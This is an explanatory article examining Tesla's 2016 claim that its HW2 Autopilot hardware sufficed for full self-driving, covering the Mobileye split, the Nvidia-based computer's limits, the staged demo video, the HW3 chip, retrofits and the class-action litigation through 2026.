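# Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 2 and the claim that it was enough for full self-driving

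## What did Tesla promise in October 2016, and why was it building its own system?

Tesla is an American maker of electric cars led by Elon Musk. Its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers, brakes, holds a speed and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. On 19 October 2016 Tesla said that every car leaving its factory now had all the hardware needed for driving with no human at the wheel. That hardware, usually called HW2, consisted of eight cameras, a radar, ultrasonic sensors and a computer built on Nvidia chips. Tesla began selling an option named Full Self-Driving (FSD) on the basis of this hardware. It replaced the computer in 2019 with one of its own design, and in 2026 it said that the replacement could not drive unsupervised either.

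The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver must supervise throughout and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 4 car needs no human on standby but drives itself only under stated conditions, such as within one city or in fair weather. A Level 5 car has no such limits and can drive itself wherever a competent human could drive. Autopilot in 2016 was a Level 2 system, as *Watch What Tesla’s Fully Autonomous Future Looks Like* (Korosec, 2016) explained. A Level 2 system can make frequent mistakes and still be useful because the driver catches them, but a Level 5 system has no driver to do so.

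All of this depends on a computer that can interpret camera images quickly. Each image reaches the computer as a grid of numbers, and a neural network performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them. Engineers train the network on a great many example images, adjusting the multipliers (the "weights") until the outputs are right, rather than choosing them by hand. Early layers of the network respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into lane lines, vehicles and pedestrians. Other software then uses the result to steer and brake.

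Two numbers describe how much of this work a chip can do. Operations per second is the chip's peak rate of elementary calculations, usually given in trillions (TOPS). Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can move to and from its memory. If bandwidth is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for weights and intermediate results.

Suppose a network's first layer applies 64 small filters, each three points by three, to colour images of a million points. Each filter needs 27 multiplications and about as many additions at every point, so one image takes roughly 3.5 billion operations. Eight cameras at 30 images a second bring that to about 0.8 trillion operations per second for the first layer alone. A network may have dozens of layers, though designers usually shrink the image from layer to layer, which keeps the total down. The computing power needed therefore depends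 on the network, and in 2016 nobody had a network that could drive a car unsupervised.

### The break with Mobileye

The first Autopilot relied on vision technology from Mobileye, an Israeli firm that supplied collision-detection systems to 27 carmakers. From the autumn of 2014, Tesla fitted its cars with Mobileye's EyeQ3 image-processing chip, one forward camera, a radar and ultrasonic sensors. It released Autopilot's automatic steering a year later. As late as December 2015, Tesla said it was staying with Mobileye, according to the headline of Korosec's *Tesla* (2015).

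In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Model S, with Autopilot engaged, hit a tractor-trailer. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Tesla and Mobileye parted at the end of July, according to Globes' *Mobileye chairman slams Tesla on safety*. At first Tesla said only that Mobileye could not keep pace with Tesla's product changes, and Musk called the separation inevitable.

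The quarrel became public in September. Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, said in Reuters' *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016) that Mobileye had left because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". He said Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that was not designed to cover all possible crash situations, and that Tesla was boasting of its abilities while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Two days later, Mobileye said in a statement reprinted in Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016) that it had raised concerns about hands-free driving since May 2015. According to the statement, Musk had agreed in person that Autopilot would require hands on the wheel, but Tesla then launched a hands-free mode anyway. Mobileye also objected that Tesla had blamed first the camera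 and then the radar for the Florida crash.

Tesla said Mobileye had learned of Tesla's own vision system and "attempted to force Tesla to discontinue this development, pay them more" and use Mobileye products in future cars, according to Reuters' *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016). When Tesla refused, a spokeswoman said, Mobileye ended its support for future hardware and presented a commercial decision as a safety decision.

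The two accounts disagree more about motive than about events. Mobileye conceded that it knew Tesla had a small vision team, and Electrek noticed that Mobileye's statement did not answer Tesla's most serious allegation, that Mobileye had threatened to cut off EyeQ3 chips for the existing Autopilot. Mobileye is the only source for Musk's alleged assurance about hands on the wheel. Reuters could not verify the exchanges, and Mobileye declined to supply further evidence (*Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving*, 2016). But drivers could let go of the wheel for minutes at highway speed, and even the stricter update that Musk announced that September allowed up to three minutes behind another car. Mobileye may well have feared for its reputation and also disliked equipping a future competitor. On either account, Tesla now needed a new computer and its own vision software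 to run on it.

### The announcement of 19 October

During the September quarrel, a Tesla spokeswoman said the company had never described Autopilot as autonomous or as a self-driving car. Five weeks later, Tesla (2016) announced that all its new vehicles, including the forthcoming Model 3, would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability at a safety level substantially ...". That sentence contains three claims, and Tesla had very different grounds for each.

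The first claim is that the sensors are sufficient. Eight cameras covered the full circle around the car at a range of up to 250 metres. Twelve ultrasonic sensors detected objects at nearly twice the distance of the earlier set, and a forward radar worked through rain, fog and dust. Tesla argued that this system looked in every direction at once, partly on wavelengths that no eye can see, while a human looks only one way at a time. *4 Reasons Why Tesla's Autonomous Driving Announcement Matters* (Korosec, 2016) pointed out that Tesla left out lidar, the laser ranging that Google, Ford and others were using for their driverless cars. Coverage is a reasonable argument about what information reaches the computer, but it doesn't establish what the computer can do with that information.

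Tesla gave less support for the second claim, that the computer was sufficient. It said the new computer had more than 40 times the computing power of its predecessor, which ran a Level 2 system with one camera, but the announcement did not estimate how much full self-driving would require. On the press call that day, Musk said the cars had the "hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy", and he named both the cameras and the "Compute Power". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), issued in a later class action over the claim, quotes these remarks.

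Tesla's product page promised self-driving in "almost all circumstances", which strictly falls short of Level 5, and a probability of safety "at least twice as good as the average human driver". Tesla's public evidence at the time was that the Florida death was the first known one in 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one per 60 million miles for vehicles worldwide. One death is too few to estimate a rate with any precision, and the usual 95% interval runs from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. Those miles were also driven with a human supervisor and a Mobileye chip, so they could not show how safely the new hardware would drive alone.

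Tesla did attach conditions. The written announcement said that Tesla would calibrate the system over millions of miles and switch on features as it validated them. In the meantime the new cars did less than the old ones: they temporarily lacked automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control. Regulators do not appear in that text, but Musk brought them up on the call. According to Fehrenbacher (2016), in *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*, he said that validating the software and acquiring regulatory approval would take "some time", and that "the foundation is laid for the cars to be fully autonomous". Asked about regulators, he answered that the matter was outside Tesla's control. (In the class action, the plaintiff has presented evidence that Tesla never applied for approval to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in California.)

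Tesla made its promise conditional on the software and the law, but not on the hardware. An unconditional claim is hard to defend for the computer, because how fast it has to be depends on the software it will run, which Tesla had yet to write.

### The price and the timetable

Buyers had previously paid $3,000 for Autopilot's convenience features. Electrek (2016) reported that night that Tesla now offered Enhanced Autopilot, which used four of the cameras, for $5,000, and a full self-driving package, which used all eight and brought the total to $8,000. Tesla had already decided that owners could lend a self-driving car to friends and family but could earn money with it only on a future "Tesla Network".

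Mike Ramsey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Korosec that people had expected autonomy to cost perhaps $100,000 and that only taxi fleets would be able to afford it. "We now have a price for full autonomy," he said, though it did not yet exist. Korosec called it unprecedented in the industry to load cars with hardware that might go unused for years.

Tesla expected the new cars to match the old Autopilot within two or three months, but they took closer to six (Brown, 2021, *Tesla Full Self-Driving reveal, 5 years on*). Full autonomy was to follow by 2018. Musk's most concrete promise was a demonstration by the end of 2017, in which a Tesla would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York and then park itself, "without the need for a single touch including the charger".

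In May 2017 Musk wrote on Twitter that the cross-country drive was still planned for the end of the year, that it was "Just software limited", and that any car with HW2 would be able to do it. Tesla did not make the drive that year. In May 2019 Musk wrote that Tesla "could have gamed" the trip the year before. He said it would happen later in 2019, and that every owner of FSD would then be able to make it. In October 2021, Brown found that Tesla still had not done it. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Tesla did not dispute that it had yet to provide the cross-country capability.

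### Doubts, and the demonstration video

Outside observers were sceptical from the start, mostly about regulation and software. Jessica Caldwell of the car-shopping site Edmunds called the option a "vanity purchase" until the rules caught up, and expected rivals to have matched Tesla by then. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, said the regulatory path would be slow until engineers had identified all the rare situations and trained the cars to handle them. Michael Harley of the car-valuation company Kelley Blue Book, in remarks that The Auto Channel printed beneath Tesla's text, thought that communication between cars was the missing piece and that fitting the cameras, radars and processors was "not a challenge". None of the three raised the computer's speed as a concern in these remarks.

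Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Guidehouse Insights, told Brown in 2021 that the Level 5 hardware statement "was a lie five years ago and remains a lie today", and noted that Tesla had already upgraded the computer twice. The upgrades are good evidence that the statement was wrong, but weaker evidence of what Musk believed in 2016.

Some criticism came from Tesla's own engineers, but the press reported it only years later. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Musk had overruled engineers who tried to talk him out of removing the radar because cars might crash if something blocked the cameras. Tesla removed the radar in 2021, so that dispute was about a later, smaller set of sensors, and the accounts that bear directly on October 2016 are about a film.

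Tesla released the film within hours of the announcement. It shows a Model X driving through streets and along a highway to Tesla's headquarters, then parking. According to the opening caption, the man in the driver's seat "is not doing anything". Musk tweeted, "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)". In December 2021 the New York Times published the recollections of former Autopilot engineers. According to The Drive's summary, *Former Tesla Employees Say 2016 ‘Full Self-Driving’ Video Was Staged*, they said Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, using technology that its customers' cars did not have.

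Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, later confirmed the mapping under oath. Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reported his July 2022 deposition in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said the car followed a predetermined, 3D-mapped route from a house in Menlo Park to Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs, and one test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park with nobody in it. Asked whether the film showed what a production car could do at the time, Elluswamy said, "It does not."

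Tesla's defence is that the film showed a goal. Elluswamy testified that its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". Emails obtained by Bloomberg give this some support. The Detroit Bureau quotes Musk telling the Autopilot team, about a week before the launch, that he would present "what the car *will* be able to do", and "not that it can do this". According to Carscoops, he wrote in the same correspondence that it was "fine to hardcode some of it", because production code would replace the shortcuts in a later update. *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* (Carpenter, 2023) also notes in the company's favour that it has consistently told drivers they must stay attentive.

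But the public did not see the emails, only a caption and a tweet, both in the present tense. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) reported that Musk had dictated the caption's wording himself. The film was weak evidence for the hardware claim in any case. A map made in advance does part of the work that a car on an unfamiliar road has to do from its cameras, and one successful run along one route cannot show how much computing the rest of the world's roads would require.

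## What was inside HW2 and HW2.5, and why did it fall short?

Tesla claimed that the car's sensors and computer were enough for full self-driving. When it moved to HW3 in 2019, it kept all eight camera positions but replaced the old computer, which had only half the processors of the Nvidia product it was based on.

### The sensors

Three of the eight cameras look forward through the windscreen from beside the mirror. According to Electrek's *A look at Tesla’s new Autopilot hardware suite*, the main camera has a 50-degree field of view and a range of 150 metres. Only the narrow camera, which covers 35 degrees, reaches the 250 metres Tesla advertised. The wide camera covers 150 degrees but reaches only 60 metres. A camera spreads a fixed number of pixels across its view, so a wider view leaves fewer for each object. The cameras in later HW3 cars produce images 1,280 pixels across. At that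 resolution, a car 1.8 metres wide spans roughly 15 to 18 pixels at the far end of each camera's range.

Two more cameras sit in the pillars between the doors and point outwards and forwards, towards crossing traffic. Another two, inside the Tesla badges on the front fenders, point back along the car into the neighbouring lanes. The eighth points backwards from above the number plate. Heaters keep snow and ice off the lenses.

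The forward radar measures distance directly by sending out radio waves and timing the echo, whereas software has to infer distance from a single camera's image. Tesla said the radar could see through bad weather and "even the car ahead", according to the announcement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet*. The twelve ultrasonic sensors measure short distances in the same way, using sound. The previous set reached about five metres, and Tesla said the new one reached nearly ten. That range is enough for parking or detecting a car alongside, but not for detecting a vehicle approaching fast from behind.

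### Half of a Drive PX 2

On the press call in October 2016, Musk said that Tesla had picked "the Nvidia titan GPU" after a close contest between Nvidia and its rival AMD. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with many small arithmetic units that work in parallel, which suits neural networks as well as graphics. Two days later, Electrek's *All new Teslas are equipped with NVIDIA’s new Drive PX 2 AI* (2016) reported that Nvidia had corrected Musk, saying the computer was a Drive PX 2.

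Drive PX 2 was a family of boards. *NVIDIA Announces DRIVE PX 2* (Smith, 2016) describes the full version, which Nvidia launched that January. It had two systems on a chip (SoCs), each combining general-purpose processor cores and a small GPU, plus two larger, separate GPUs of Nvidia's Pascal generation. The board drew 250 watts and needed liquid cooling. Nvidia called this version AutoChauffeur and offered it for "point-to-point travel". In September, Nvidia (2016) added AutoCruise, a palm-sized version for highway driving and mapping, with a single processor that used 10 watts.

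Most people assumed that Tesla was using Nvidia's AutoChauffeur board, and at a trade show in early 2017 Nvidia staff pointed to it as the one in Tesla's cars. Then Kyle Day, a Model S owner, took his car's computer apart and found a board of Tesla's own design with one SoC and one separate GPU, according to Electrek's *Look inside Tesla’s onboard Nvidia supercomputer for self-driving*. That is half as many processors as AutoChauffeur has, or the equivalent of AutoCruise with a GPU added. Day guessed that Tesla had sized the computer's case to fit a larger board later.

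Cost may explain the choice. Nvidia was selling Drive PX 2 to carmakers' development programmes for $15,000 a unit. Tesla presumably paid much less, but it was putting a board in every car, even if the buyer never paid for the self-driving option.

According to Electrek, Nvidia estimated that one Drive PX 2 could support a Level 4 car but that a Level 5 car would need two, while Tesla hoped to make its software efficient enough for Level 5 on one. If Nvidia meant the full board, Tesla was attempting Level 5 with a quarter of the recommended processors. The estimate is weaker evidence against Tesla than it looks, because Nvidia stood to sell more computers and there was no Level 5 car to check it against.

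### What the 12 trillion operations were

Tesla's announcement described the computer's power only as more than 40 times that of its predecessor. *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware*, a CNBC report (Ferris, 2016), put it at 12 trillion operations per second but did not specify the kind of operation. Some later accounts call them floating-point operations and compare HW2 to the GTX 1080 Ti, a $700 graphics card.

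Those accounts are almost certainly wrong. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits at almost any scale, while an 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. A chip can be built to process several 8-bit integers in the time it needs for one 32-bit number. At launch, Smith rated the full Drive PX 2 at 8 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second and 24 trillion of what Nvidia called "deep learning" operations per second. He could not yet explain why the second figure was three times the first.

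*NVIDIA Teases Xavier, a High-Performance ARM SoC for Drive PX & AI* (Smith, 2016) explained in September that the new unit measured 8-bit integer operations. That month Nvidia described Pascal instructions that multiply four pairs of 8-bit numbers and add up the products in one step. Tesla's half of the board could therefore do 12 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, but only about 4 trillion operations in 32-bit floating point.

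The "40 times" figure points the same way. Electrek's *Tesla has a new Autopilot ‘2.5’ hardware suite with more computing power* (2017) rated the first Autopilot at 0.256 trillion operations per second. Twelve trillion is 47 times that, and 4 trillion is only 16 times. (By September, Smith was putting the full board at 20 trillion rather than 24. On that figure Tesla's half would reach 10 trillion, or 39 times the old chip.)

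Tesla had a reasonable case for using the integer figure, because a trained network usually loses little accuracy when engineers round its weights to 8 bits. But it is the most favorable figure available, and any part of the software that needs 32-bit precision runs at a third of that speed. The new computer also had to handle eight cameras instead of one. If the images were of similar size and arrived equally often, a 47-fold increase in total computing power was only about a sixfold increase per camera.

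Even so, 12 trillion operations per second was within the range the industry expected. Electrek wrote that estimates for Levels 3 to 5 ran from 2 to 20 trillion, "depending on who you ask", a tenfold spread that suggests nobody knew how much computing power was needed.

### Eight cameras and 110 frames per second

The 12 trillion operations per second had to be divided among the images from eight cameras. CleanTechnica's *NVIDIA* (2021) reported that Tesla trained its networks on clips that ran at 36 frames per second. That figure is not a specification of HW2, but it is a reasonable guide to the cameras' rate. At 36 frames per second, eight cameras produce 288 frames every second, which leaves about 42 billion operations per frame.

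The imaginary first layer from the previous section, with 64 filters on an image of a million points, needs about 3.5 billion operations. That is a twelfth of the budget, but the layer uses a much larger share of the memory bandwidth. It produces 64 numbers for every point, or 64 megabytes per image at 8 bits each. Writing these results to memory and reading them back for the next layer, 288 times a second, takes about 37 gigabytes per second. Wccftech's *Nvidia Drive PX 2 Uses Integrated and Discrete Pascal GPU Cores* put the memory bandwidth of each separate GPU at about 80 gigabytes per second. So this one layer could use almost half the GPU's bandwidth while leaving most of its arithmetic units idle. Engineers can reduce the traffic by shrinking the image early or keeping intermediate results on the chip, but a peak figure in trillions of operations doesn't measure this limit.

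When Tesla introduced HW3 in 2019, it rated HW2.5 at 110 frames per second. That is about 38% of the 288 frames per second that the car's eight cameras produce at their full rate, or just under 14 for each camera. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about two metres between frames at that rate, compared with 0.8 metres at the full rate.

Tesla had earlier claimed 200 frames per second for HW2, or 69% of 288. The ratings of 200 and 110 may both be correct, because each applies only to the network Tesla tested. A network with twice as many operations per frame takes about twice as long, so the same computer could process 200 frames per second with a light network and 110 with a heavier one.

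A rating below 288 also does not prove that a car cannot drive itself, because software can skip frames or check the rear camera less often than the forward ones. But the rating of 110 means that HW2.5 could not run Tesla's test network on everything its cameras recorded. The Nvidia computer also seems to have made poor use of its peak speed. Csongor's *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers* gives HW3's peak as 144 trillion operations per second, which is 12 times the Nvidia computer's, but Tesla claimed 21 times the frame rate, according to DV Hardware.

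### One camera in use

The first buyers could not have discovered any of this, because their cars used so little of the hardware. For the first months, those cars could not match the old Autopilot. A February 2017 software update switched on Enhanced Autopilot, which Tesla had sold as a four-camera system. Testing showed that the updated cars used only one of their eight cameras, the main forward one. An update a month later added the narrow forward camera.

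One camera at 36 frames per second is a light load for a computer that can process 110, so the computer's speed is unlikely to have caused the delay. The more likely cause is software, because Tesla had lost access to Mobileye's software and had to write its own. The delay also meant that Tesla sold cars for months before its software put a full load on their computers. Later, when all eight cameras were running, data from Autopilot's debugging mode showed them sending black-and-white images to the computer, possibly because the computer was short of processing time.

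### HW2.5 and the larger networks

Tesla had made the HW2 computer easy to replace. It sat behind a panel and could be removed by undoing a few screws, and on the day of the announcement Musk said that owners would eventually be able to upgrade it. Owners of older cars could not get HW2, because adding the new sensors would have been like a "spinal transplant", as Musk put it in AutoTrader.ca's *All New Teslas Now Get Full Self-Drive Hardware* (2016).

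In August 2017, Electrek learned that Tesla was already building cars with a revised computer, called HW2.5 internally. Electrek's sources said it had a second GPU for more computing power. Tesla denied this and said "HW 2.1" would be a better name, because the revision only had "some added computing and wiring redundancy, which very slightly improves reliability". Guru3D's *Tesla AutoPilot v2.5 PCB is showing NVIDIA Pascal and Two Parker Chips* supports Tesla's denial of a second GPU. It reported one Pascal GPU and two of Nvidia's Parker SoCs on the board. Electrek's sources were right that Tesla had added a second processing node, but it was an SoC.

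Redundancy matters more in a car without a driver, because no one can take over if a processor or a wire fails. A spare can keep the car under control long enough to stop. HW2.5 provided only some of this redundancy, since the separate GPU, which had most of the computer's arithmetic units, still had no spare. The revision also added little speed. Each SoC's small GPU has 256 arithmetic cores and the separate GPU has 1,280, so a second SoC raised the total by about a sixth.

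Tesla told Electrek that it still expected HW2 to deliver full self-driving without hardware changes. If that proved wrong, which it considered "highly unlikely", it would upgrade customers to the 2.5 computer for free. By Electrek's count, the pledge covered more than 70,000 cars. The upgrade would help if HW2 lacked redundancy but would do little if it lacked speed, because the two computers had the same number of discrete GPUs.

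The computer in HW2 and HW2.5 was too slow. On Tesla's earnings call for the third quarter of 2018, held on 24 October (CleanTechnica's *Liveblog*, 2018), Andrej Karpathy, the company's director of AI, explained why it wanted a faster one. Teslarati quotes him as saying that a network's predictions become more accurate as engineers make it bigger, and that this was a common finding in the industry. Tesla had trained large networks "that work very well", he said, but was "not able to deploy them to the fleet due to computational constraints".

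The constraint is severe because the computation a network requires can grow much faster than the number of filters in it. If engineers double the number of filters in every layer, each layer has twice as many inputs to combine and twice as many outputs to produce, so the arithmetic roughly quadruples. A computer that processed 110 frames per second with the original network would process fewer than 30 with the wider one, or between three and four per second for each camera.

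Karpathy's statement shows that Tesla's engineers had outgrown the 2016 computer within two years, while the cars still needed a driver's constant attention. The fleet he was describing included cars with HW2.5, so the free upgrade Tesla had promised in 2017 would not have solved the problem. He did not say that the larger networks could drive a car unsupervised, so his statement does not establish how much computing full self-driving needs.

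## What replaced the Nvidia computer, and what did owners receive?

Tesla designed HW3 to run the larger networks that Karpathy's team could not put into its cars. It began fitting the new computer to the Model S and Model X in March 2019 and to the Model 3 in April. On 22 April it presented the design to investors at an event called Autonomy Day.

### A chip for one kind of arithmetic

The HW3 board carries two identical chips, which Tesla designed and Samsung made. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, each has twelve general-purpose processor cores, a small GPU and two neural-network accelerators. Each accelerator is a grid of 96 by 96 cells. In every clock cycle, each cell multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the product to a running total, so the grid performs 9,216 multiplications and 9,216 additions. At two billion cycles per second, that comes to 36.9 trillion operations per second.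 Tesla rounds this down to 36 trillion, or 144 trillion for the board's four accelerators.

A GPU can do the same arithmetic, but it also has to draw graphics and run any program a customer writes. Much of its energy goes into fetching instructions and moving numbers around. Tesla only had to run its own networks. Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, the chip's engineers, reported at the Hot Chips conference in August 2019 that multiply-and-add steps made up 99.7% of the operations in an example network. They gave the accelerator eight instructions, one of which runs a whole convolution, the step in which a network slides its filters across an image. The grid also saves energy by working only in integers. According to WikiChip, a 32-bit floating-point addition uses roughly nine times as much energy as an integer one.

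The design also cuts memory traffic. In each cycle, 96 image values and 96 weights enter the grid, which multiplies every value by every weight, so 192 numbers are enough for 9,216 multiplications. Those numbers come from 32 megabytes of fast memory beside the grid. This memory can deliver about 770 gigabytes per second. The imaginary first layer with 64 filters would produce 64 megabytes of results per image, twice what the memory holds. But a separate pooling unit in the accelerator replaces each small block of results with its average or largest value. Pooling in two-by-two blocks leaves 16 megabytes to store.

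Tesla could therefore use cheap and fairly slow main memory. Each chip's memory moves 68 gigabytes per second, compared with about 80 for the Nvidia GPU it replaced. The slower memory works well only while a network's working data fits on the chip. WikiChip's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip* ranked the accelerator among the most efficient in any product then shipping, but questioned how general-purpose it was.

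### The comparison with HW2.5

Tesla's own figures for the two computers, as WikiChip and Bannon and colleagues give them, show a large gain in speed for a modest rise in power:

| | HW2.5 | HW3 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | about 12 trillion | 144 trillion |
| Frames per second on Tesla's test network | 110 | 2,300 |
| Power | 57 watts | 72 watts |
| Cost, relative to HW2.5 | 1 | 0.8 |

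Talpes, Das Sarma and colleagues (2020), in *Compute Solution for Tesla's Full Self Driving Computer*, put the gain in frame rate at 21 times. Some secondary accounts give 2.5 times instead. That number appears in Cutress (2019), in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, who was typing up the August talk as it happened, whereas McLellan (2019), in *HOT CHIPS*, reported the same talk and gave 21. The smaller number almost certainly describes a different part of the chip. In April, according to VentureBeat (2019), Pete Bannon had said that the twelve processor cores delivered "two and a half times the performance of the current solution". Those cores run ordinary code, while the accelerators run the networks. (VentureBeat made a slip of its own, reporting a cost reduction of 80%. Tesla's slide shows 0.8 times the old cost, a reduction of 20%.)

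Nvidia disputed a different comparison, in which Tesla set its computer's 144 trillion operations per second against 21 trillion for Nvidia's newer Xavier chip. Nvidia's Csongor replied that Xavier delivered 30 trillion, and that Nvidia also sold a computer, Drive AGX Pegasus, built from pairs of chips rated at 160 trillion per pair. MIT Technology Review concluded that Tesla's board had less than half the computing power of Nvidia's equivalent. Nvidia was right about peak speed, but Tesla's computer had to fit the space and limited cooling of cars already on the road and use less than 100 watts. Tesla's engineers said they had found nothing on the market that met those limits at the speed they wanted.

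HW3 can process 2,300 frames per second, eight times what the car's cameras produce. Part of that margin is for redundancy. Each of its two chips receives the images from all eight cameras and produces its own plan for the car, which acts only if the two plans agree. Each chip also has its own power supply, and each supply feeds four of the cameras. "Any part of this could fail, and the car will keep driving," Musk said.

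Two identical chips running the same software can catch a hardware fault but not a mistake in that software. Tesla's engineers said at Hot Chips that the frame rate was high enough for the car to drop a frame if the chips' plans differed, but Tesla did not fully explain what would happen if the plans kept differing. A discussion beneath *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC*, the engineer James Hamilton's notes on Autonomy Day, included the point that even pulling over requires a plan that the computer can trust.

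Redundancy also reduces speed. The engineers said that the two chips could either share the work or duplicate it. If each chip does the whole job, the computer processes about 1,150 frames per second instead of 2,300. Doubling the filters in every layer would quadruple the arithmetic and cut that rate to about 288, which is what the cameras produce, leaving no spare capacity.

### A project that began before HW2

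According to WikiChip, Tesla formed the chip's design team in February 2016, the month it hired Bannon, who had worked on chips at Apple. That was before the Florida crash and the break with Mobileye, and eight months before Tesla announced HW2. The team released the design for manufacturing in August 2017. Bannon and colleagues counted 14 months from architecture to that release, which suggests that detailed work started around June 2016, also before the October promise.

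This could be ordinary product planning. Tesla took three years to get from a new chip team to a chip in a customer's car, so it had to start in 2016 to have a better computer in 2019. Saving 20% on a part that goes into every car is a good reason to design a chip even if the old one is adequate. An anecdote in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) fits this reading. Bannon asked Musk in 2016 whether he was really willing to pay for a custom system, and Musk replied, "Well, will we win?"

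The design targets suggest more doubt about HW2. The engineers wanted at least 50 trillion operations per second from each chip, more than four times the rating of the whole HW2 computer. They also required the new board to fit HW2 cars, which suggests that someone expected those cars to need it. Cutress's notes on the talk describe HW2 and HW2.5 as "pre-FSD". But the engineers listed these goals in 2019, after Tesla had decided on retrofits, and did not say when they had set them.

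The starting date alone is therefore weak evidence of what Tesla believed in October 2016. Musk's remark on an earnings call on 3 May 2017 is harder to excuse. He said that the "compute power required for at least level 4 to level 5 autonomy" had been in every Tesla since October. The chip team was then three months from finishing a computer with 12 times the peak speed. Musk may still have hoped that efficient software would make HW2 sufficient, but he had approved the replacement and gave investors no hint of the uncertainty.

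### Who paid for the new computer

HW2 and HW2.5 cars were much easier to upgrade than first-generation cars, which lacked the new sensors and which Tesla did not convert. The new board had the same shape and connectors as the old one, and a technician could fit it in the same slot behind the glove compartment without touching the cameras. Tesla began the upgrades with employees' cars in December 2018.

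Owners who had bought FSD outright paid nothing for the new computer. In 2021 Tesla began offering FSD by subscription, and it asked subscribers with HW2 or HW2.5 cars to pay $1,500 for the upgrade. Within days it cut the price to $1,000.

Tesla's 2016 statement covered every car, whether or not the buyer chose the FSD option, so subscribers were paying for something Tesla had told them their cars already had. Tesla could argue that subscribers had no claim to free hardware because they had never paid for full self-driving in advance. In 2022 an owner in Washington State won a judgment ordering Tesla to install HW3 without charge, and the judge cited Tesla's promises about cars sold since 2016. It was a default judgment, entered because Tesla didn't contest the case, so the court did not test Tesla's defence.

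### The admissions about HW3

Tesla made the same promise for HW3 that it had made for HW2. In its press release for Autonomy Day, it said the new computer "will enable full-self driving via future over-the-air software updates". Musk told the audience that over a million cars would be fully self-driving within a year.

The first clear retreat came in January 2025, when Musk was asked on an earnings call whether HW3 cars would need new hardware. Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed for a Tesla owner, quotes his answer. Musk said Tesla would have to replace the computer for people who had bought FSD, and that this would be "painful and difficult", but "we'll get it done". He added that he was rather glad not many people had bought the package. On the same call, he announced plans to launch unsupervised FSD in Austin by June, Fortune (2025) reported.

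In October 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said the company had not given up on HW3. But on 22 April 2026 Musk said, "Hardware 3 simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD," and blamed its memory bandwidth.

The admission affects far more cars than HW2's failure did. *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 快科技, cites an estimate of about four million HW3 cars worldwide. Tesla has promised new hardware only to the owners who bought FSD, which sold for as much as $15,000.

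### What Tesla has offered since

A second retrofit would be harder than the first. In April 2026 Musk said Tesla would offer to replace HW3 computers with the next generation, AI4 (also called HW4), which it had been fitting to new cars since January 2023. This time the cars would also need new cameras. He said service centres would be too slow, so Tesla would have to build "micro factories or small factories in major metropolitan areas".

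There is no sign that Tesla has converted any customer's car this way. In June 2026 Migliaccio & Rathod, a firm suing Tesla, alleged that Tesla had not carried out any of the promised retrofits. The allegation alone is not proof, but Tesla has announced nothing since that contradicts it.

Before the October earnings call, shareholders voted on questions for Tesla to answer. In fifth place was the question of when HW3 owners would learn whether they could have a free upgrade. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla passed over it and answered questions with fewer votes. Nobody mentioned HW3 or a retrofit during the call. According to 快科技, Musk also gave no update on the small factories at the shareholder meeting on 3 December.

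Tesla has also offered HW3 owners a trade-in discount and v14 Lite, a reduced version of its newer software. A picture in Lambert's October article for Electrek is labelled "Tesla HW3 overheat fsd v14 lite", which suggests that some cars had the software by then. v14 Lite may make an old car drive better, but HW3 cannot run unsupervised FSD, so the software still requires an attentive driver and does not provide what Tesla promised in 2016 and again in 2019.

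The newest offer came at the December meeting. A shareholder who owned one of the cars asked whether owners like him could transfer their FSD purchase to a new AI4 car and get a discount on the car. Musk said yes, but gave no amount, starting date or conditions. Two days later, Hale (2026) found in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* that Tesla's website still listed the transfer programme as having ended on 31 March.

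A transfer would save thousands of dollars for an owner who was going to replace the car anyway, since they wouldn't have to buy FSD twice, but it offers nothing to someone who wants to keep the car. The new car would not yet drive unsupervised, because version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began releasing on 21 November 2026, still requires the driver to watch the road. Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, said in October that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027.

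### The courts

In the main American case, California buyers accuse Tesla of misleading them about the hardware. A class action lets many people sue together if their shared questions outweigh their individual ones. Judge Rita Lin certified classes of California buyers in August 2025. Tesla does not buy conventional advertising and reaches its customers directly, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). Lin reasoned that thousands of those customers had probably seen the hardware statement on Tesla's website.

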